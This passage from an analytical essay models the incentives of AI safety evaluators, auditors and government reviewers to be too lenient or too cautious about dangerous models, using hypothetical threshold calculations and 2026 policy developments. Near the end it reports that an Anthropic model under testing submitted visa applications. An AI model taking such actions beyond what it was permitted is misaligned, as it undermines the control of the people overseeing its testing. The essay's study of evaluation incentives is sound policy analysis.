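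These cases show that dependence does not always silence an evaluator, but they are a selected sample. METR disclosed that its post about GPT-5.6 Sol needed review and approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. Readers can't tell whether METR changed or omitted anything to get that approval. An evaluator that softened its conclusions before sending the developer a draft would leave even less evidence.

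Researchers could look for softened verdicts by comparing evaluators' drafts with the published reports, or by surveying staff anonymously, as Public Citizen did with the FDA's medical officers. They could also check whether evaluators who depend on a developer for access reach milder conclusions about the same model than those who don't. A difference would suggest leniency, though the independent evaluators might have tested the model less thoroughly.

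### Developers who gain from looking dangerous

A developer may welcome a finding that its model is dangerous, because the finding also advertises what the model can do. After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Sam Altman accused the company of marketing through fear. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing the company to someone who has built a bomb and announces, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, so he had his own reasons to belittle the warning.

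The argument applies to OpenAI too. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that worrying test results about scheming and planning support OpenAI's claim that it is on course for human-level AI. Developers can promote such results by choosing which evaluators get access and which findings to feature in their safety documents. Leicht fears that the public will get used to alarming results and begin to suspect evaluators of helping with publicity. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is also sympathetic to people who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing.

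However, warnings can hurt the company that issues them. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* argues that Anthropic's strict limits on Fable 5 hurt it financially and drew endless customer complaints, and that its loud warnings about Mythos invited government scrutiny. A company that wanted only publicity could have issued the warnings without the limits. But these harms do not rule out a commercial motive, since a company may misjudge how customers or governments will react.

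A finding of danger can help or hurt a developer. Reporting that Heron can break into hospital networks makes the model sound impressive, but reporting that it is too dangerous to sell, even with its filters, stops the company from earning money from it. The most profitable verdict may be that Heron has frightening abilities but the company's safeguards make it safe to release. An evaluator who wanted to please the developer would then exaggerate the capability and understate the remaining risk, so the same report could contain both a false alarm and a missed danger.

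Some developers may prefer a restricted release, for example if a few large customers will pay more for exclusive access. They would have no reason to contest a verdict that their model is dangerous, and might criticise an evaluator who called it ordinary. In Leaver's model, that kind of one-sided criticism makes less able officials too tough.

### People who complain about clearances

Prendergast warns that the model fits poorly when someone harmed by leniency can complain, as a crime victim may when the police fail to arrest a suspect. Leaver similarly expects the bias to shrink as more informed groups take an interest. Many groups could criticize a mistaken clearance of an AI system, including rival companies, security researchers, the developer's own staff and campaigners.

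Even a developer's business partner may complain about its model. Amazon reportedly alerted the government to the weakness in Fable 5, though Tom's Hardware notes that it had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing. SiliconANGLE, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called the Treasury Secretary. Amazon did not confirm the details. If the reports are accurate, Amazon helped start the dispute over the model.

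These critics need access to the model and an affordable way to test it. Only staff and invited evaluators can examine a model that stays inside the company, and few outsiders can run a long laboratory trial. The pressure towards leniency is therefore likely to be strongest when evaluators are judging an unreleased model or a danger that is expensive to test.

A non-profit evaluator may have a further reason to be strict. If its donors support it because they worry about AI, repeated reassuring reports could make its work seem less necessary. Researchers may also admire a colleague who discovers a new danger more than one who confirms that a model is harmless. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the same few philanthropic, corporate and government funders recur across the outside organisations, so the preferences of a few donors could matter a great deal. But an evaluator that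 exaggerates may lose credibility with governments and developers, and METR did accept Anthropic's "low" rating of the catastrophic risk from its July models.

### Ways to make honest verdicts safer

Leaver recommends independent public audits that publicise regulators' good decisions as well as their mistakes. Prendergast's results suggest checking decisions that nobody has challenged. For AI, a public body could retest a random sample of cleared models with stronger elicitation. Prendergast also suggests longer deliberation, but this is harder to arrange when evaluators have only days or weeks before a release.

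Other proposals would weaken the developer's control over evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a separate fund assign evaluators to developers and pay the evaluators for completing stages of the work, whatever they conclude. An arbitrator would settle disputes about access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control and have legal protection for agreed tests, so that they don't soften their conclusions for fear of a lawsuit.

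According to Kalkar and colleagues, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028. California will certify independent evaluators but does not require developers to use one, so an evaluator that angers a developer there could still lose that developer's business.

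## Which pressure wins: a threshold model with numbers

An evaluator can face both pressures at once. An official who lets a dangerous model through may have to explain it at a hearing, and an auditor who flags a harmless one may lose a client. Which pressure is stronger depends on how likely each error is to be discovered and how much the evaluator would then suffer. The illustrative calculation below combines these quantities using hypothetical numbers and is not a published result.

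### Society's threshold and the evaluator's

Suppose the evaluators have finished testing Heron and put the probability that it is dangerous at *p*. Let F be the cost to society of a false alarm, including the benefits that users lose, and let M be the cost of a missed danger. If the evaluators flag Heron, the expected cost is (1 − p)F, because flagging is a mistake only if Heron is harmless. If they clear it, the expected cost is pM. Flagging is better for society when

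pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F/(F + M)

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a simple game with this structure. An evaluator gains 1 if an AI behaves well after deployment, loses 1 if it misbehaves, and gets 0 if the AI stays in the laboratory. Giving up a gain of 1 is as bad as losing 1, so F and M are equal. The evaluator should therefore withhold the AI if it is more likely than not to misbehave.

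For severe harms, M is much larger than F. Suppose wrongly withholding Heron would cost society $10 million and wrongly releasing it would cost $990 million. In units of $10 million, F is 1 and M is 99, so society's threshold is 1%.

An evaluator who cares only about its own position compares different quantities. Let *f* be the penalty it suffers if people discover a false alarm, and *m* the penalty if they discover a missed danger. Let *a* and *b* be the chances of exposure for a false alarm and a missed danger respectively. The expected penalty is (1 − p)fa for flagging Heron and pmb for clearing it, so the evaluator flags Heron when

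p > fa/(fa + mb)

### An auditor and an official

In this example, an auditor works for Heron's developer, which exposes half of the auditor's false alarms (a = 0.5). Investigators trace only one missed danger in 20 to the auditor (b = 0.05). A second evaluator, an official, can block models quietly, so only 2% of the official's false alarms come to light (a = 0.02). But outsiders test the models that the official clears and expose half of the missed dangers (b = 0.5).

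Each evaluator may suffer equally for both errors (m = f) or 20 times as much for a missed danger (m = 20f).

| Evaluator | Penalties | Flagging threshold | Compared with society's 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | m = f | 91% | Far too lenient |
| Auditor | m = 20f | 33% | Far too lenient |
| Official | m = f | 3.8% | Too lenient |
| Official | m = 20f | 0.2% | Too cautious |

If Heron has a 2% chance of being dangerous, society does better to withhold it, but only the official with the heavier penalty for missed dangers would withhold it. If the chance is 0.5%, society does better to release it, but that official would still block it.

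The official with equal penalties is too lenient even though missed dangers are 25 times as likely to come out as false alarms. Critics of drug regulation would expect such an official to be too cautious. But a missed danger is also 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, and the difference in exposure makes up for only part of this. An evaluator is too cautious when

(b/a) × (m/f) > M/F

The left side is 25 × 20 = 500 for the official with the heavier penalty, which is well above 99, and at most 2 for the auditor.

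The argument about drugs works better when the two errors do similar amounts of harm, as when delaying a good drug kills about as many patients as approving a bad one. If M equalled F, society's threshold would be 50%, and the official would be too cautious with either set of penalties. The auditor who suffers 20 times as much for a missed danger would also be too cautious.

The auditor's bias can also cost society far more than the official's. The overcautious official's worst decision is to block a model with just over a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, which adds about $8 million to society's expected costs. The auditor with equal penalties would clear a model that was 90% likely to be dangerous, which adds about $890 million. The gap would be smaller if a false alarm cost much more than $10 million, for example because the withheld model would have sped up medical research.

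### Penalties with a ceiling

There is no obvious limit to the harm a missed danger could do, but an evaluator can lose only its money, its clients and its good name. Its threshold therefore stops falling once the penalty reaches this ceiling, while society's threshold continues to fall as the possible harm grows. Suppose 20f is the most the official can suffer:

| Cost of a missed danger | Society's threshold | Official's threshold |
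|---|---|---|
| $990 million | 1% | 0.2% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $100 billion | 0.01% | 0.2% |

The same official is too cautious about the smallest of these harms and too lenient about the largest.

Legal penalties can be small compared with the harm. Under California's law SB-53, a developer that violates its own published safety policy faces a fine of at most $1 million per violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). If a developer would lose $10 million by withholding Heron and feared only one such fine, releasing it would be cheaper however likely the model was to be dangerous, even if the developer was certain to be caught. Developers have more to fear, including lawsuits and lost customers, but no company can pay out more than its assets and insurance cover.

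Most evaluators also care about other people, and even a little concern makes a big difference when M is so large. Suppose the auditor with equal penalties loses as much from either error, once exposed, as society loses from a false alarm. If the auditor gives society's losses a tenth of the weight it gives its own, its threshold falls from 91% to 5.7%. The thresholds in the tables therefore reflect only the evaluator's own incentives, which a conscientious evaluator may resist.

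### Evaluators with a reputation to protect

Fixed penalties leave out how people form an opinion of an evaluator. In 2001 the political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts modelled this problem for elected leaders. Snyder (2011), in an article for Stanford's business school, recounts Shotts's example of California's governor, Earl Warren, who in 1950 championed a law that made all state employees swear they were not Communists. Seven months earlier Warren had denounced a similar oath for university staff, but an election was now approaching and the public was frightened.

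In the model, as Devdariani explains in *Agency Problems in Political Science* (2022), voters think one of two policies is probably better but do not know whether their leader is competent. Competent leaders are more likely to choose correctly, and the popular policy is more likely to be correct, so choosing it makes a leader look competent. A less competent leader who has evidence for the unpopular policy may therefore choose the popular one, which Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts call pandering.

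The incentives change if voters learn the results of one policy more often than those of the other. A leader who is likely to win re-election has a reason to choose the policy whose results stay hidden. A leader who is likely to lose may prefer the one whose results come out, because only a visible success could win voters back. In the 2001 model, less competent leaders sometimes choose an unpopular policy that they think is wrong, hoping it will succeed by accident. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts call this "fake leadership".

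AI evaluators could face a similar choice. Suppose a government renews an evaluator's contract only if the evaluator seems more likely to be able than a rival, who has a 50% chance of being able. Able evaluators are right 95% of the time and less able ones 60%. The government later learns the truth for half of the cleared models and none of the withheld ones.

| Probability that the evaluator is able | If the truth proves it right | If the truth proves it wrong |
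|---|---|---|
| 70% before the verdict | 79% | 23% |
| 40% before the verdict | 51% | 8% |

The evaluator at 70% keeps the contract unless it is shown to be wrong. Suppose it is one of the less able evaluators and, after testing, estimates a 60% chance that Heron is harmless. Clearing Heron carries a 20% risk of losing the contract (a 40% chance of being wrong times a 50% chance that the error is discovered). Flagging Heron carries no risk, so the evaluator has a reason to flag a model it thinks is probably harmless.

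The evaluator at 40% keeps the contract only if its verdict is proven right. Even if its tests give only a 40% chance that Heron is harmless, clearing Heron gives it a 20% chance of keeping the contract, while flagging Heron gives it none. It therefore has a reason to clear a model it thinks is probably dangerous.

The example leaves out what the government would infer from the verdict. It also assumes that a clearance is as likely to be proved right as proved wrong, but in practice a single successful attack can refute a clearance, while years of harmless use may not confirm it. Struggling AI evaluators therefore probably have less to gain from gambling than struggling politicians do. If developers' protests reveal whether warnings were right more often than events reveal whether clearances were right, the incentives reverse, and a well-regarded evaluator has a reason to clear doubtful models,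 as in Leaver's model of regulators.

### Verdicts that people bother to check

Somebody has to look for an error before it can come out, and looking takes time. In a chapter of Devdariani's thesis written with Alexander Hirsch, voters make the effort to learn how a policy turned out only if the answer could change how they vote. So they generally check the unpopular policy more often than the popular one.

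If checking takes very little effort, voters check both policies and leaders have no reason to pander. If it takes a great deal of effort, voters check neither. In between, they may check only one, and leaders may then choose a policy to attract or avoid attention. When less competent leaders are much worse than competent ones, these choices can do so much damage that voters would be better off if they could not check at all. The published version, *Voter attention and electoral accountability* (Devdariani and Hirsch, 2023), finds that voters pay most attention in close races, when information about the leader is most useful.

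By the same reasoning, *a* and *b* depend partly on what people expect of a model. If everyone thinks Heron is a minor update, a danger verdict will surprise them enough to examine it closely. If everyone expects Heron to be as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, they will examine a clearance instead. Either way, an evaluator can avoid scrutiny by agreeing with the general opinion, so the errors that everyone shares may be the least likely to be discovered.

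People may also pay attention to the wrong thing. *When the light shines too much* (Trombetta, 2020) finds that voters can watch politicians' actions too closely and learn too little about whether those actions were right. In the same way, a company's announcement that its model is too dangerous to release makes headlines, but a retest two years later may not.

### The position of evaluators in late 2026

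A developer's in-house team has a reason to be lenient when a flag would stop a release, because managers who lose sales will question the verdict. When a flag only adds safeguards, *f* is small and the team can be cautious, as Anthropic and OpenAI were in 2025.

Few companies have a strong internal check on such decisions, judging by their published policies. Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than that.

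Outside auditors are about to become more common. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. In December the companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to set up its own safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and publish a schedule for technical controls before the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027, it should also have basic standards for those controls, and it hopes to have convened independent board members to check that it is complying.

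None of the five gives an auditor power over a release, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It is also unclear how much the auditors will examine. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the controls aim to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor who checked only this would not judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

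The companies will hire the auditors, so an auditor who raises a false alarm may lose a client within weeks, while a missed danger may not be discovered for years. This suggests that auditors will lean towards leniency, but the arrangement is too new for there to be direct evidence. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points to similar conflicts of interest among the credit-rating agencies that bond issuers paid before the 2008 financial crisis. It also reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before releasing Llama 4. In simulations, testing 20 variants raised the expected score of the best one by about 50 points. The example shows that a developer can make a result look better by choosing which tests the public sees, although it concerns a model's quality rather than its danger.

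A bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives would make outside audits compulsory, require incident reports and protect whistleblowers, according to EY (2026). Compulsory audits would guarantee work for auditors as a group, but each auditor could still lose clients to a more agreeable rival unless someone other than the developer chose the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers.

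It is unclear which way non-profit evaluators are biased, if at all. They risk losing access if they displease a developer and losing credibility if they miss a danger. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are evidence only against a strong bias towards leniency.

The US government has gained more access to models before release. CGTN (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the government evaluate their new models. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that officials went through the rules with companies on 4 August but did not publish them.

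This secrecy probably hides missed dangers more than false alarms. A developer that receives an unfavourable result can dispute it in private, but outsiders who might challenge a favourable one do not know the rules behind it. If *b* falls more than *a*, reviewers have a reason to be more lenient.

Other pressures push officials towards caution, because a visible incident can quickly attract political attention. An Anthropic model undergoing testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the incident prompted the first action of the White House's AI task force. The task force told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If developers comply, *b* will rise.

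Officials may also fear their own superiors. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom the government chose to lead its evaluation centre, was forced out within days of starting. A reviewer who can lose the job that easily has a reason to favour the conclusions those superiors prefer.

| Evaluator | Likely bias | Basis |
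|---|---|---|
| In-house team whose flag would stop a release | Lenient | Argument, plus one disputed case: METR found that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was accelerating |
| In-house team whose flag only adds safeguards | Cautious | Argument, plus evidence that companies flagged models in 2025 without proof of danger, though this does not show that they were *too* cautious |
| Auditor hired by the developer | Lenient | Argument, with parallels from finance |
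| Non-profit that depends on the developer for access | Unclear | Mixed evidence from METR's published reviews |
| Government reviewer without power to block a release | Unclear | Argument: secrecy favours leniency, and fear of incidents favours caution |
| Government official who can block a release | Cautious | Argument, with mixed evidence from drug regulation |

The type of danger may matter more than the type of evaluator. Suppose an auditor suffers 20 times as much from an exposed missed danger as from an exposed false alarm, and the developer exposes half of the auditor's false alarms. In hacking, where outsiders can easily test a released model, they might expose half of the missed dangers, and the auditor's threshold would be 4.8%. In biology, they might expose only one in 50, and the threshold would be 56%. Society would want biology to have the lower threshold of the two, because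 the possible harm is greater.

### Vague verdicts

An evaluator can also protect itself by avoiding a definite verdict. Take the auditor with the 33% threshold in the first table, and suppose it can also report that the evidence is inconclusive. Nobody can prove that report wrong, but it annoys the client. Assume this harms the auditor a tenth as much as an exposed false alarm. The auditor will then clear a model only if it puts the probability of danger below 10%, flag it only above 80%, and call the evidence inconclusive in between.

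The effect of a vague verdict depends on who acts on it. Anthropic's 2025 policy treated it as a warning, but a company that required proof of danger would treat it as permission to release the model.

Company policies are often vague too. Stelling and colleagues found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Outsiders can hardly show that a company accepted too much risk if it never stated a limit.

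### Errors that nobody looks for

A low chance of exposure also discourages evaluators from looking for their own mistakes. Suppose another week of testing Heron would cost the auditor $50,000 and have a 1% chance of revealing a danger that earlier tests missed. Because a missed danger would cost society $990 million, the extra week is worth $9.9 million to society. If an exposed miss would cost the auditor $5 million, and only one miss in 20 becomes public, the week is worth $2,500 to the auditor. Even if every miss became public, the week would be worth $50,000 to the auditor, which only equals the cost of the tests.

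This problem can get worse without any change in the auditor's threshold, because the threshold depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*. If new secrecy rules halved both chances of exposure, the auditor would flag the same models on the same evidence, but it would have half as much reason to collect better evidence.

A developer that investigates its own work may also find errors that nobody else would have found, as Anthropic did with the gap in its filters against biological weapons. If regulators punish a company as severely for errors it reports as for errors it hides, the company has a reason not to look for them. A much smaller penalty for self-reported errors would reduce this problem, and the size of that penalty matters because the task force demands incident reports.

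People are even less likely to look for false alarms about withheld models. Retesting takes staff and computing power, and a company that is happy to keep the model for its own research gains little by showing that the public could have used it safely.

### Random retests and continued testing

A public body could raise *b* by retesting cleared models. It should choose the models at random, so that evaluators cannot predict which verdicts it will check. It should also use more elicitation than the original tests did, because otherwise the retests would tend to miss the same dangers. Developers or outside evaluators could raise *a* by continuing to test models that a company has withheld.

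Suppose the public body retests half of all cleared models and finds every danger in them. Suppose, separately, that continued testing reveals one in ten of the false alarms that would otherwise stay hidden. The thresholds of the auditor and the official would change as follows:

| Evaluator | Threshold now | With retests of cleared models | With continued testing of withheld models |
|---|---|---|---|
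| Auditor, m = f | 91% | 49% | 92% |
| Auditor, m = 20f | 33% | 4.5% | 35% |
| Official, m = f | 3.8% | 2.6% | 19% |
| Official, m = 20f | 0.2% | 0.13% | 1.2% |

Retesting cleared models moves the three lenient thresholds towards society's 1%, but makes the overcautious official slightly more cautious. Continuing to test withheld models nearly corrects the overcautious official, but makes the others more lenient. A government would therefore need to know which way an evaluator is biased before choosing a correction.

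Retests alone cannot bring the lenient evaluators' thresholds down to 1%. Even if every missed danger came out, the auditor's threshold would be 33% with equal penalties and 2.4% with the heavier penalty for missed dangers. The official's would be 2.0% with equal penalties. The evaluators would also need a larger penalty for missed dangers or a smaller one for false alarms. For example, if a guaranteed contract cut the false-alarm penalty to a fifth for the auditor with the heavier penalty for missed dangers, retesting half the cleared models would lower its threshold to about 0.9%.

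*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors", like the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would raise *m* as well as *b*, since the auditor would lose all its clients, not just one. The proposal relies on experience in other industries and has not been tried in AI. President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could commission retests if it had enough staff and access.

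A retest could wrongly report a danger in a harmless model that an official has cleared. If this happened to more than one harmless model in 1,000, the official with the heavier penalty would be safer blocking every model, however good its test results. For the auditor with the heavier penalty, the threshold is one in 40, because the auditor has more to fear from raising false alarms. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) works out the best auditing policies for several situations, but leaves noisy or partial checks as an open problem.

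Snyder describes a 2010 model of the news media in which Scott Ashworth and Kenneth Shotts found a similar effect. Even unbiased journalists make mistakes, and a politician may avoid a good but unpopular policy for fear of mistaken criticism. Journalists who criticise only when the evidence is overwhelming can leave the politician freer to do the right thing. A retesting body could likewise require a working demonstration before announcing that an evaluator had missed a danger. It would also have to consider what the evaluator could have known, because an evaluator who expects blame for failing to use tools that did not yet exist has the same reason to block everything as one who expects mistaken retests.

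Retests would probably change evaluators' behaviour more on hacking than on biology. Hacking tests are far cheaper and quicker than laboratory trials, so a public body with a limited budget might retest mostly hacking verdicts and leave evaluators as lenient as before about biological weapons.

Continued testing of withheld models need not make evaluators more lenient if the penalty for a mistaken warning is reduced. If five times as many false alarms are discovered and each carries a fifth of the penalty, *fa* stays the same and so does the threshold. The company can then release a harmless model sooner, and the evaluators can learn from the error without having more reason to fear issuing the next warning.
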